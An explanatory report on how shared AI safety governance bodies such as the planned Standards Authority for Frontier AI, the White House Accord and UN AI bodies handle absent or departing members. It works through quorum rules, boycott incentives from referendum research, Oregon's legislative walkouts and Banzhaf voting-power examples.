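# Withdrawal, boycotts and empty seats in shared AI governance bodies

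## Which AI bodies share decisions, and how members can leave them

A shared AI safety board is a body in which several AI developers, governments or other parties hold seats and jointly decide AI safety matters, such as which tests a model must pass before release or who may audit a laboratory. A company or government that expects to lose a vote can stay away from the meeting, and one that dislikes the whole arrangement can leave or never join. The board's founding rules, if they cover these cases, determine whether the remaining members can still make decisions, whether someone else takes the empty seat, and what penalty, if any, the absent party faces.

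AI bodies have little experience with such rules, which parliaments and treaty organisations have long used. Most of the AI bodies described below were formed in 2025 or 2026, one is still only planned, and few have faced a walkout under written seat rules.

### Five ways of not taking part

A member that abstains is present, or counts as present, but votes neither yes nor no. Some governments abstained in December 2024, when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

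A boycott means staying away from a body, or from some of its decisions, in protest while keeping membership or the right to it. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the standards body they are now planning. Google would be boycotting it if it remained a member but sent nobody to meetings until the other two dropped a testing requirement.

A member withdraws when it chooses to end its own membership. In October 2020, for example, the digital-rights group Access Now withdrew from the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and civil-society groups. In a suspension, the body temporarily takes away some of a member's rights, typically the vote, but the membership continues. If a developer had concealed a serious incident, a standards body might suspend it until it filed a full account.

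A party refuses to join when it never joins a body, or never signs an agreement, that was open to it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary code open to all developers of those models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* counted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended the signing of the White House Accord in September 2026 but did not sign. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign, so calling them refusers rather than non-signatories would be a guess.

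### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The closest thing AI developers have to a shared safety board is still only a plan. In late September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described how the three companies intend to create a standards body without government oversight and launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed the outline. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea goes back to a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in July. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

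A news aggregator has since claimed that SAFA is already running, but neither the three companies nor any major outlet is known to have confirmed this. For now, it is safer to assume that SAFA is still a plan.

The fullest account of SAFA's intended work is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, certify independent auditors, and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of that testing, but some in the group doubt that CAISI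 has enough resources.

Membership is even less settled. The planners have discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, but the reports don't cover how many votes each founder would hold, whether a founder could leave, or how much notice it would have to give. If one of the three founders left, the body might lose a good part of its budget, since Hassabis wrote in July that the money for such a body would probably come mostly from industry.

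Developers may become subject to SAFA's standards without having a seat in it. 李 reports that the planners do not expect to include Meta, or many developers of open models, in the first round of evaluations. Their models could still come under the standards later if they reach a capability threshold, whose criteria SAFA itself would set. A developer could then face standards that three of its competitors had written. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, made this complaint before the plan had a name. The Straits Times quotes his charge that the dominant American laboratories were forming a "cartel", and his question about who gets to take part in writing the rules. The weight of the complaint depends on how SAFA could enforce its standards, which Stan notes is still undecided. A standard that SAFA cannot enforce on outsiders would have little effect on Cohere or Meta unless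 customers or governments began to demand it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no board, though it has had dates since December. President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia.

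Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, in which each company promises four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its own board of directors that oversees the rest. All four layers apply to the individual company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies' only collective commitment is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

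The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories' first known joint step was to meet the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. The task force is a government body, and the companies hold no seats on it. It is headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection agency (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), which gives it until about mid-February 2027.

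A Reuters report carried by CNA gives the deadlines from the December meeting. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance, which is softer wording than for the other deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which Semafor still calls nonbinding.

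None of the press accounts quotes a clause on voting, leaving or replacing a signatory. A one-page pledge is unlikely to contain one, though only the full official text can rule it out. In practice, a company could stop complying tomorrow without legal penalty under the Accord. It would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's goodwill, but those consequences depend more on current politics than on any rule.

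The listed signatories have already changed once. The September list has Musk signing for xAI, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX, another Musk company, and does not mention xAI. Nobody seems to have objected, and the change had little effect because the body has no votes. In a voting body, a corporate merger or takeover would raise the questions of whether the new owner inherits the seat and whether two members that merge have two votes or one.

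### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for research and good practice on the safety of the most advanced models. They said it would have a charter and an executive board. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's work consists of publications, shared research and recommended practices, which members are not bound to follow. Public descriptions do not explain how a company leaves the Forum or what then happens to its place on the board, but the Forum's charter or bylaws may.

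李 presents SAFA as an attempt to create a body with more power to act and a direct role in testing and evaluation. The same article cites a person who had worked with the Forum and doubts the value of another organisation, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry about risk. A member has little reason to leave in protest from a body that cannot outvote it. The more SAFA can decide, the more it will need rules about seats, which the Forum has been able to do without.

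### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and a mixed commission

The United Nations has two new AI bodies that work on different principles. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who sit as individual experts. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel presented its first annual report in July, and that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations on the grounds that these would politicise the evidence. Governments have no seats on the panel, so they cannot withdraw from it. They can reject its findings or press an expert to resign, but only a resignation would leave a seat empty.

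All 193 UN member states belong to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and companies, researchers and civil-society groups take part alongside them. The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a second follows in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues describe plenary debates and statements but mention no votes on binding rules, so a government that doesn't attend, or sends only working-level officials, loses a chance to speak but keeps its freedom of action. The Dialogue could also lapse, because the General Assembly has so far given it a mandate for only one more session, while the panel has a three-year remit.

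A third body has a membership closer to that of a shared board. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunication agency helped to launch in July 2026, has roughly 44 members, including heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Its declared priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it is not a safety board. Its seats can still fall empty without any protest, because presidents lose elections and executives change jobs. A founding text has to say whether a seat belongs to a person, an office or an organisation. If it doesn't, the body may end up treating an ordinary retirement as a walkout and arguing over it.

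### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Under the proposed design, any sovereign state may join without a test of political values, and the agenda focuses more on development and access to AI than on safety rules. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO with fourteen other international AI instruments and bodies in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored each out of 5, adding a point if it had published its charter, if it had defined who its members were, if it had set rules for voting, and if it had its own budget and its own secretariat. WAICO scored 1, while the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, which they counted as one case, scored 3.

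That study dates from June 2026, when WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose but no specified way of making decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement at the Shanghai conference in July. Such agreements between states usually cover voting and withdrawal, so the June finding may be out of date, and any assessment of WAICO should start from the signed text.

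### Why Meta and Nvidia oppose new oversight bodies

Two of the six companies behind the Accord have argued against stronger joint arrangements, and their resistance has had effects. 李 reports that the White House had considered a public-private AI regulator and even drafted an executive order, but the process stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and both accounts may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further.

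Zuckerberg set out his reasons in a post on 15 September, three days after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Thomas's *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (2026) summarises them. Zuckerberg argued that competition already rewards safety, because users will abandon models that do not do what they want, and a laboratory that neglects alignment (making models behave as people intend) "will fall behind". He saw liability as a further incentive, since a laboratory whose model causes harm faces large claims. He also argued that each company can act alone. Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen its security without asking others to do the same, and it already used independent evaluators, which "other labs can just do" as well. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that Meta wants neither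 a public nor a private body to govern AI, and would leave each company responsible for its own products. According to Observator News' *Meta şi Nvidia fac front comun şi resping apelurile de încetinire*, Zuckerberg had said in August that no rule should delay an American model by even a month.

Huang goes further. According to Observator News, he sees no need for new US laws on AI safety and says there is no need to choose between fast innovation and safe products. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products. He also shares the view that regulation would put American firms at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and he has dismissed predictions that AI could destroy humanity as unscientific.

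The dispute is over whether self-interest gives a company enough reason to prevent the harms that matter. Lawsuits and lost customers help deter harms that a buyer notices or a court can trace to one firm. They are less effective when a cautious company would lose its lead to a rival that takes no precautions, which is the problem a joint body would have to solve. The Muse delay shows that Meta will sometimes hold back a product on its own, but this is one case, based on Meta's own account, and it does not show what Meta would do if waiting meant losing the market.

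Joint action also carries an antitrust risk that acting alone does not. Amodei has asked for antitrust permission so that rivals can coordinate a slower pace. Thomas quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responding that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

Two weeks after Zuckerberg's post, he and Huang signed the Accord. Their signatures fit their arguments, because the text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Meta also joined the Frontier Model Forum, so it is evidently willing to join a body with its rivals. Both companies seem to resist a body that could overrule them. A designer who wants them on a shared board should expect them to scrutinize the voting and exit clauses first.

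### Which bodies have a rule for an empty seat

"No rule exists" means that the founders have not yet settled the terms of membership, or that somebody has read the complete founding documents and found no rule. "No rule found" is a weaker claim, used where public accounts of the body mention no rule but the charter or resolution may still contain one.

| Body | Who holds the places | Published rule for an empty seat | Where to check |
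|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA (planned) | Unsettled; three founding companies | None exists yet | Its charter, once there is one |
| White House Accord | Six companies; no votes reported | None found | The one-page official text |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | None found | Charter or bylaws |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | None found | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
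| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | None found | The same resolution |
| AI for Good Global Commission | About 44 leaders and executives | None found | Its terms of reference |
| WAICO | States; 29 signed in July 2026 | None found | The signed agreement |

Designers have the most room to shape SAFA, because its founders have not yet written its rules. The founders, and anyone who drafts or assesses a similar board, have three questions to answer.

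Whether a body can still decide when a member is missing depends on its quorum, the number of members who must be present for a decision to be valid, and on whether an absent member's vote still counts in the total. If SAFA's three founders required unanimity among all members, any one of them could block a standard by not attending.

The remaining members can leave an absent member's seat empty, give it to a newcomer or divide its votes among themselves. Each choice shifts power between those who remain and changes what the absent member can expect to find if it comes back.

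Bodies differ in whether their decisions still affect companies outside them. A company that drops out of the Accord escapes its commitments altogether. But customers, insurers or governments might still expect a developer outside SAFA to meet SAFA's standards, even though it would have had no vote on them.

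## Counting votes when a member stays away

Suppose a shared AI safety board has seven members with one vote each, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes. Four members favour a rule requiring every new model to pass an outside test before release, and three oppose it. With all seven present, the rule fails because it needs five votes (two-thirds of seven is 4.67).

If one opponent stays away, the result depends on the voting base, the total against which the board measures the two-thirds. If only members present and voting count, the base shrinks to six and the rule passes, because four votes are exactly two-thirds. If all seven seats count, the supporters still need five votes, so the rule fails and the absence has the same effect as a no vote.

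| Members present and voting | Yes votes needed if only they count | Yes votes needed if all seats count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 (nothing can pass) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 (nothing can pass) |

The wording also determines how abstentions count. "Members present and voting" normally excludes abstainers, so if one opponent attended but abstained, the testing rule would pass by 4 to 2. "Members present" includes abstainers in the total, so the rule would fail in the same case.

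When only votes cast count, an opponent who boycotts a meeting may let the other side win, much as the Soviet Union did in 1950 when the UN Security Council acted on Korea in its absence. This gives opponents a good reason to attend, but it also lets a small group pass rules when few members turn up. When all seats count, an opponent loses nothing by staying away, and accidental absences hurt a proposal's supporters. A proposal with five supporters fails if one of them is ill, and the board can't decide anything if three members are absent. It must also decide whether a permanently vacated seat still counts as one of the seven.

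### How high a quorum can safely be

If a board sets its quorum too high, opponents can block a proposal by staying away, even if they lack the votes to defeat it.

On the same board, with a quorum of six, five members now support the testing rule and two oppose it. If the opponents attend, they lose by 5 to 2. If both stay away, the five members present fall short of a quorum and the rule cannot pass. Two members have then blocked a proposal that had the required two-thirds support, although blocking it would normally take three no votes.

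With a quorum of five, the two opponents cannot block the rule by staying away. The five supporters make up a quorum by themselves and pass it 5 to 0.

The same reasoning works for a board of any size. Let *k* be the number of yes votes a proposal needs when every seat counts, and let *q* be the quorum. A proposal that would pass at full attendance has at least *k* supporters, who remain in the room if every opponent leaves. If *q* is no higher than *k*, the meeting is still valid and the proposal still passes, because the departures removed only votes against it. If *q* is higher than *k*, opponents can block a proposal with exactly *k* supporters by leaving. The highest safe quorum is therefore *k*, which is five on a board of seven with a two-thirds rule.

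SAFA would have very little room for error in setting a quorum. If its three founders were its only voting members and adopted a two-thirds rule, a proposal would need two yes votes. The highest safe quorum would also be two, because a quorum of three would have the same effect as a unanimity rule.

The safe quorum protects a proposal only if its supporters attend. When the threshold is a share of all seats, a supporter's absence adds no new problem, because a proposal with fewer than five yes votes fails anyway. When the threshold is a share of votes cast, opponents can sometimes block a proposal by staying away, even though it would pass if they attended. Suppose one of the five supporters is ill. If both opponents attend, the proposal passes by 4 to 2. If they stay away, only four members are present, the board misses its quorum of five, and the proposal fails.

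### When voting no helps the other side

This gap is wider under a simple majority, because a proposal can then pass with fewer votes. Suppose the board of seven has a quorum of five and decides by a majority of votes cast. With two members travelling, three supporters and two opponents attend, and the rule passes by 3 to 2. If the opponents stay home instead, only three members are present and the rule fails for lack of a quorum. In this no-show effect, opponents who come to vote no help the proposal pass by completing the quorum.

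The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gives a similar example in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*. In the example, 48% of the electorate favours a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% does not intend to vote. If the rules require half the electorate to take part, the 5% can defeat the proposal by staying home. The Commission therefore advises against quorums in referendums.

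Lowering the quorum from five to four would not help the three supporters in the example, since three members are still too few. A board can remove any advantage opponents gain by staying away if it requires a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum attendance. Researchers call the first requirement an approval quorum and the second a participation quorum. If the board requires at least three yes votes as well as a majority of votes cast, the rule passes whether or not the opponents come. If it requires four, the rule fails in both cases.

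### What studies of referendums found

Most research on the no-show effect concerns referendums, where quorums are common. *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe* (Stockwell and Atikcan, 2026) cites a count in which 60 of the 154 countries with referendum laws use quorums.

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two campaigns, one for a reform and one for the status quo, that each choose how much to spend on getting their supporters to vote. In its worked example, with no quorum, both sides spend the same amount, expected turnout is 50%, and the reform has an even chance. With a quorum of 25%, the status quo side does best to stop campaigning and hope that turnout falls short, while the reformers spend about 40% more. Expected turnout falls to 31%, but the reform's chance rises to 59% because hardly anyone votes against it.

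In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, expected turnout is 50% without a quorum. A quorum of 40% lowers it to 35% and cuts the reform's chance of passing to 43%. They call this the quorum paradox, because the quorum pushes turnout below a level it would otherwise have exceeded. If the quorum is above about 49%, neither side campaigns and nobody votes. They advise a designer who wants a certain turnout to set the quorum below half that level.

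A 2006 count by Foley covered 1,117 local property-tax measures in Oregon, each of which needed 50% turnout as well as a majority to pass. Of these, 141 won a majority but failed because turnout was too low. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted to reach 50% turnout, even if all of them had voted no. In those cases, low turnout helped opponents more than the extra no votes would have. The count does not show how many people stayed home deliberately.

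Evidence from national referendums supports the same conclusion. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then belonged to the European Union, and found that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Stockwell and Atikcan studied 223 referendums in 37 European countries since 1972 and found that political parties were more likely to call for a boycott where a quorum applied. Such calls were also more likely in less mature democracies and when the question concerned sovereignty, so a quorum is only one reason for a boycott. Countries choose their own quorum rules, and those that adopt quorums may differ in other ways that affect turnout.

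Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers assign the rules. In *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2013) put 144 students at the University of Heidelberg into groups of nine for 48 rounds of voting. In each round, each student learned whether they were for or against a change, then named the most they would pay to vote. The computer drew a random cost, and the student voted if their limit covered it. Members of the winning side earned money. Some rounds had no quorum, while others required either four votes in total or three votes for the change.

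Average turnout was 53.8% with no quorum, 47.0% with the approval quorum and 39.9% with the participation quorum. Opponents of the change accounted for the fall. The researchers counted students as boycotting if they would pay nothing to vote. The participation quorum made opponents 57 to 69 percentage points more likely to boycott, depending on how many allies they expected to have. The approval quorum made them 17 to 23 points more likely to do so.

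The second figure may partly reflect the design, which gave participants no reason to vote except to win. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, repeated the experiment with 216 students and paid a small bonus for voting, to represent people who vote out of duty. The approval quorum then had no significant effect on boycotts, but the participation quorum still did. When opponents expected to be in a slight majority, for instance, the participation quorum cut their turnout from 67% to 40%. It also made results less representative by helping whichever side was in the minority.

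The experiments used groups of nine students, about the size of a board, but the students could not talk to one another. Two AI companies could arrange a boycott together, and would probably know beforehand how the other members intended to vote. But companies on a board act under their own names, and one that skips a vote on safety testing may have to explain its absence to customers and governments. The experiments therefore cannot predict how often board members would boycott. They do show that people notice the incentive to stay away and act on it, even without anyone organising them.

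### Alternates, proxies and second meetings

Alternates and proxies are good remedies for accidental absences. An alternate is a named substitute who attends when the regular representative cannot. A proxy authorises another member to cast the absent member's vote. Either would prevent the five-member majority from losing a vote through illness, though a proxy would do so only if the rules count it towards the quorum as well as in the vote.

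Neither substitutes nor proxies stop a boycott, since a company that wants to break the quorum will not use them. Proxies could also give one member a majority. A member holding three would cast four of the seven votes, so a board that allows proxies should limit each member to one.

If a board lowers the quorum for a second meeting, members who boycott can delay a proposal but cannot block it. For example, the board might require six members at its first meeting and, if too few come, five at another meeting a week later. Indian company law goes further for shareholders' meetings. If the second meeting also lacks a quorum, the members who attend become the quorum. On a safety board, such a rule would need proper notice and an unchanged agenda. Otherwise the majority could call the first meeting for a date when it knew its opponents would be away, then pass whatever it liked at the second.

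The remaining drawback is the delay. A week's delay would hardly matter for an auditing standard, but it could decide the outcome if the board had to rule on a model due for release in three days. Urgent decisions need a quorum that the board can meet at the first attempt.

### Oregon's penalty for missing sessions

A board can also penalise absence, as Oregon has tried with its legislature. The state constitution requires two-thirds of each chamber to be present, which is 20 of the 30 senators, but a bill needs only 16 votes to pass the Senate. Eleven absent senators can therefore block a bill that has enough votes to pass. The highest safe quorum would be 16, because any majority large enough to pass a bill could then meet the quorum on its own.

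In 2022, Oregon voters approved Measure 113, a constitutional amendment that disqualifies legislators with ten or more unexcused absences in a session. Republican senators still walked out in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon high court says 10 GOP state senators who staged long walkout* (2024), their six-week boycott was the longest in the state's history and stalled hundreds of bills. KLCC's *Republicans are a no-show in Oregon Senate as contentious bill vote nears* (2026) reports that the senators mainly wanted to block Democratic bills on guns and transgender care, and that they returned after winning significant concessions.

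Ten senators had reached the limit, and they disputed when the penalty began. Justia's *Knopp v. Griffin-Valade* quotes the amendment, which bars a legislator from office "for the term following the election after the member's current term is completed". Oregon elects senators in November, before their terms end in January, so on a literal reading the first election after a completed term comes years later. The senators argued that they could therefore serve one more term before the bar applied. The Oregon Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on 1 February 2024 and applied the bar to the next term. The Los Angeles Times counted ten senators whom the ruling kept from seeking re-election, while OPB (2024) counted eight. According to KTVZ's *Oregon Supreme Court rules 10 GOP state senators who staged long walkout*, the bar applied to four of them in 2026 rather than 2024.

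The 2023 walkout was a poor test of the penalty because some senators may have believed they could run again before it took effect. Since the ruling, legislators have known that the penalty is immediate, but walkouts have still recurred. On 18 February 2026, all 12 Republican senators missed a session shortly before a vote on moving a gas-tax referendum from November to May. The other 18 senators were enough to pass the bill but too few for a quorum. *Oregon Senate Republicans end one-day walkout* (Nanguneri and Maldonado) reports that most House Republicans also stayed away, and that enough members of both parties returned the next day for a quorum. The Senate Republican leader did not say whether he had made a deal with the Democrats.

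Five days later, House Republicans boycotted a floor session over the same referendum and the Democrats' handling of a workplace complaint. The House voted on no bills that afternoon, according to KLCC's *House Republicans boycott Oregon Legislature over workplace complaint, gas tax vote* (2026). The delayed bills included a bipartisan measure to fund wildlife conservation. Breaking a quorum delays the whole agenda, including proposals the absentees may support.

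Both boycotts in 2026 were far shorter than the one in 2023. Measure 113 may be part of the reason, but two episodes in one month are weak evidence. The measure also has a large gap, since Nanguneri and Maldonado note that legislators can miss up to nine days without consequence. The referendum bill had to become law by 25 February, one week after the Senate walkout began, so the senators could have stayed away until the deadline passed without reaching ten absences. *Oregon lawmakers wrap for 2026 session* (Nanguneri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill after that date. Republicans claimed credit for delaying it, and opponents of the new referendum date went to court.

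An AI safety board that copied Measure 113 would face the same difficulty with any urgent vote. It could deal with this by penalising a member for each meeting that fails for lack of a quorum, rather than waiting for ten absences. In 2023 the senators lost their chance of re-election, while their party gained the concessions. Similarly, if a board disqualified only the person who missed its meetings, the company could appoint someone else and continue its boycott. The board would therefore have to penalise the company, by fining it or suspending its vote.

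Penalties also require someone to judge which absences are excusable, and a member facing disqualification will contest that judgement. A safe quorum, which the remaining members can meet on their own, avoids this dispute. If Oregon's Senate had needed only 16 members present, the majority could have continued its work in 2023 without punishing anyone.

### The case for a high quorum

A low quorum creates the opposite danger, that a few members can bind all the others. If the board of seven had no quorum and counted only votes cast, three members could meet and pass an expensive testing rule by 2 to 1. The four absent companies would have to follow a rule that only two members had supported, and they might ignore it or leave the board.

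Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues list three reasons people give for quorums in referendums: a decision with low turnout may lack legitimacy, those who vote may not represent the whole electorate, and important changes should have broad support so that a bare majority cannot override a minority. Zwart (2007) gives the second reason some theoretical support, showing in *Fixing the quorum* that there is a quorum at which the outcome matches the preference of the whole population, including nonvoters. A designer would still have to find that level, and the laboratory results suggest that a wrong guess can make outcomes less representative.

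A minimum number of yes votes more directly prevents a few remaining members from making decisions. If at least four of the seven members must vote yes, no rule can pass without the support of a majority of the seats, however few people attend. Opponents who leave do not make this requirement harder to meet, because it counts only yes votes. A two-thirds rule still protects the minority, since three no votes defeat any proposal on a board of seven, but the three opponents must attend to cast them.

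For routine decisions, a board of seven should require two-thirds of votes cast and at least four yes votes, with no separate attendance quorum. Under this rule, a proposal can pass by 4 to 0 while three members who would have opposed it are absent, so the board must give everyone enough notice and allow alternates.

Some decisions do need nearly every member's support. If five companies agree to pause training above a certain scale, but the two absent members run the largest training programmes, the pause will achieve little. Charter changes also need wide support because they alter the terms on which every member joined. For these decisions, the board can count all seats and set a higher threshold, such as six yes votes out of seven. Two members could still block a proposal by staying away, but they could also block it by voting no, so a boycott would give them no extra power.

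## Deciding who gets an empty seat

When a company leaves a shared board, its seat and votes remain in the board's rules until somebody decides what to do with them. The remaining members have seven main options. Their choice can affect which rules pass, even if no member changes its opinion.

### Seven options for the seat

The board can freeze the seat, leaving it empty but still counting its votes in the voting base, so the absent member in effect votes no on everything. Freezing suits a boycott that may soon end, because the member can return to the position it left and no competitor has gained votes in the meantime. Each frozen seat makes proposals harder to pass, because fewer members must supply the same number of yes votes.

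Shrinking the board means abolishing the seat and applying the same percentage to the smaller total. This makes sense when the seat has nobody left to represent, for example because a company has stopped developing advanced models or merged with another member.

The remaining members can also divide the departed member's votes in proportion to the votes they already hold. If the percentage threshold stays the same, this produces the same results as shrinking the board, because the remaining members' votes stay in the same ratio. The best argument for it is that if votes are based on contributions to the budget, members who take over the departed company's dues can fairly claim its votes too.

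An empty seat can pass to the next in line, the highest-ranked outsider on some fixed measure, such as the computing power a developer uses for training. Northern Ireland fills ministerial posts in a similar way when a party declines them. This method is quick, and it could bring in a developer that the board's standards already affect.

The hard part is choosing the measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reserves some seats on its board for the states most advanced in the field. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how a working group in 1988 compared six ways of apportioning these seats, including by population, nuclear research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. A later group of experts largely agreed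 on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them. AI developers would probably have the same argument about computing power, revenue and number of users. If they argued about it after a seat fell vacant, everyone would know which company each measure favoured.

An empty seat can be filled by an election within its constituency, such as developers or civil-society organisations, so that only a member of that constituency can take it. If a digital-rights group left, another civil-society organisation would replace it, and developers would not gain the seat. Each constituency needs enough candidates, however, and there are few developers of the most advanced models. Every member also needs a constituency. Mayhew notes that a state outside all of the IAEA's geographical areas cannot sit on its board. Nvidia might likewise be ineligible for a seat on an AI board if the constituencies were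 model developers, governments and civil society.

A board that expects newcomers can hold the seat in reserve. Unlike a frozen seat, a reserved seat does not count in the voting base, so it doesn't make decisions harder to reach. The board could later offer it to a Chinese laboratory or a developer of open models without taking votes from anyone.

Finally, the board can give the seat to an independent member with no models to sell, such as a university scientist, so that no competitor gains from the exit. But if the remaining companies choose this member, they may choose someone who tends to agree with them. An independent member also cannot commit the departed company to following the rules.

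### Counting decisive votes on a board of five

Suppose a board has 100 votes and needs 60 to pass a rule. Four of its five members are developers. A has 30 votes, B has 25, C has 20 and D has 15. The fifth member, E, is an independent research institute with 10.

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a member's vote decides the outcome. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members with enough votes to pass a rule, and checks which members each combination could not lose. A, B and E together have 65 votes, and the rule would fail if any of them changed sides, so all three are decisive. A, B, C and E together have 85 votes, but only A is decisive, because the combination would still have 60 or more votes if any one of B, C or E changed sides.

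| Members voting yes | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 75 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 70 | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 65 | A, B, E |
| A, C, D | 65 | A, C, D |
| A, C, E | 60 | A, C, E |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 90 | None |
| A, B, C, E | 85 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D, E | 75 | A, C |
| B, C, D, E | 70 | B, C, D |
| All five | 100 | None |

There are 26 decisive votes in all. A has 8, B and C have 6 each, D has 4 and E has 2. Each member's share of the voting power is its number of decisive votes divided by 26. B has five more votes than C but no more power, because those five votes don't change the outcome in any combination.

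Now suppose D leaves. The next table compares the original board with three ways of handling D's 15 votes. The last row shows how many combinations of yes and no votes would pass a rule.

| | D present | D's votes frozen | D's votes shared pro rata | D's votes given to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's power | 31% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| B's power | 23% | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| C's power | 23% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
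| D's power | 15% | – | – | – |
| E's power | 8% | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| Combinations that pass | 12 of 32 | 4 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Freezing the votes gives A a veto, since B, C and E have only 55 votes between them. It also makes rules harder to pass, because a quarter of the combinations succeed instead of three-eighths.

Pro rata sharing keeps that proportion at three-eighths. It raises C's share of the votes from 20% to 23.5% but lowers its share of the power from 23% to 17%, because A and B now hold 65% of the votes and can pass a rule by themselves.

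If E receives D's votes, E will have 25. Any three of the four members can then pass a rule, but no two can, so all four have equal power, even though A has 30 votes and C has 20.

These differences can decide whether a proposal passes, even when no member changes its position. Suppose only A and B, with 55 votes between them, favour a rule that requires a costly outside audit. The rule fails if D is present and votes no, if D's seat is frozen, or if E holds D's votes. It passes if D's votes are shared pro rata.

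A body can also set the threshold by keeping the same gap between it and the total number of votes. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) describes this option alongside keeping the same percentage, as pro rata sharing does, and keeping the same number of votes, as freezing does. The gap here is 40 votes, so a rule would need 45 of the remaining 85. Any two of A, B and C could then pass it, and E would never be decisive. This method treats the departed member as if it voted yes on everything.

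The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real companies form blocs, and two laboratories with similar products may nearly always vote together. The index is still useful for spotting an accidental veto or a powerless member. To see what a seat rule would do in practice, the board should also test the rule on the proposals it expects.

### Who gains voting power from an exit

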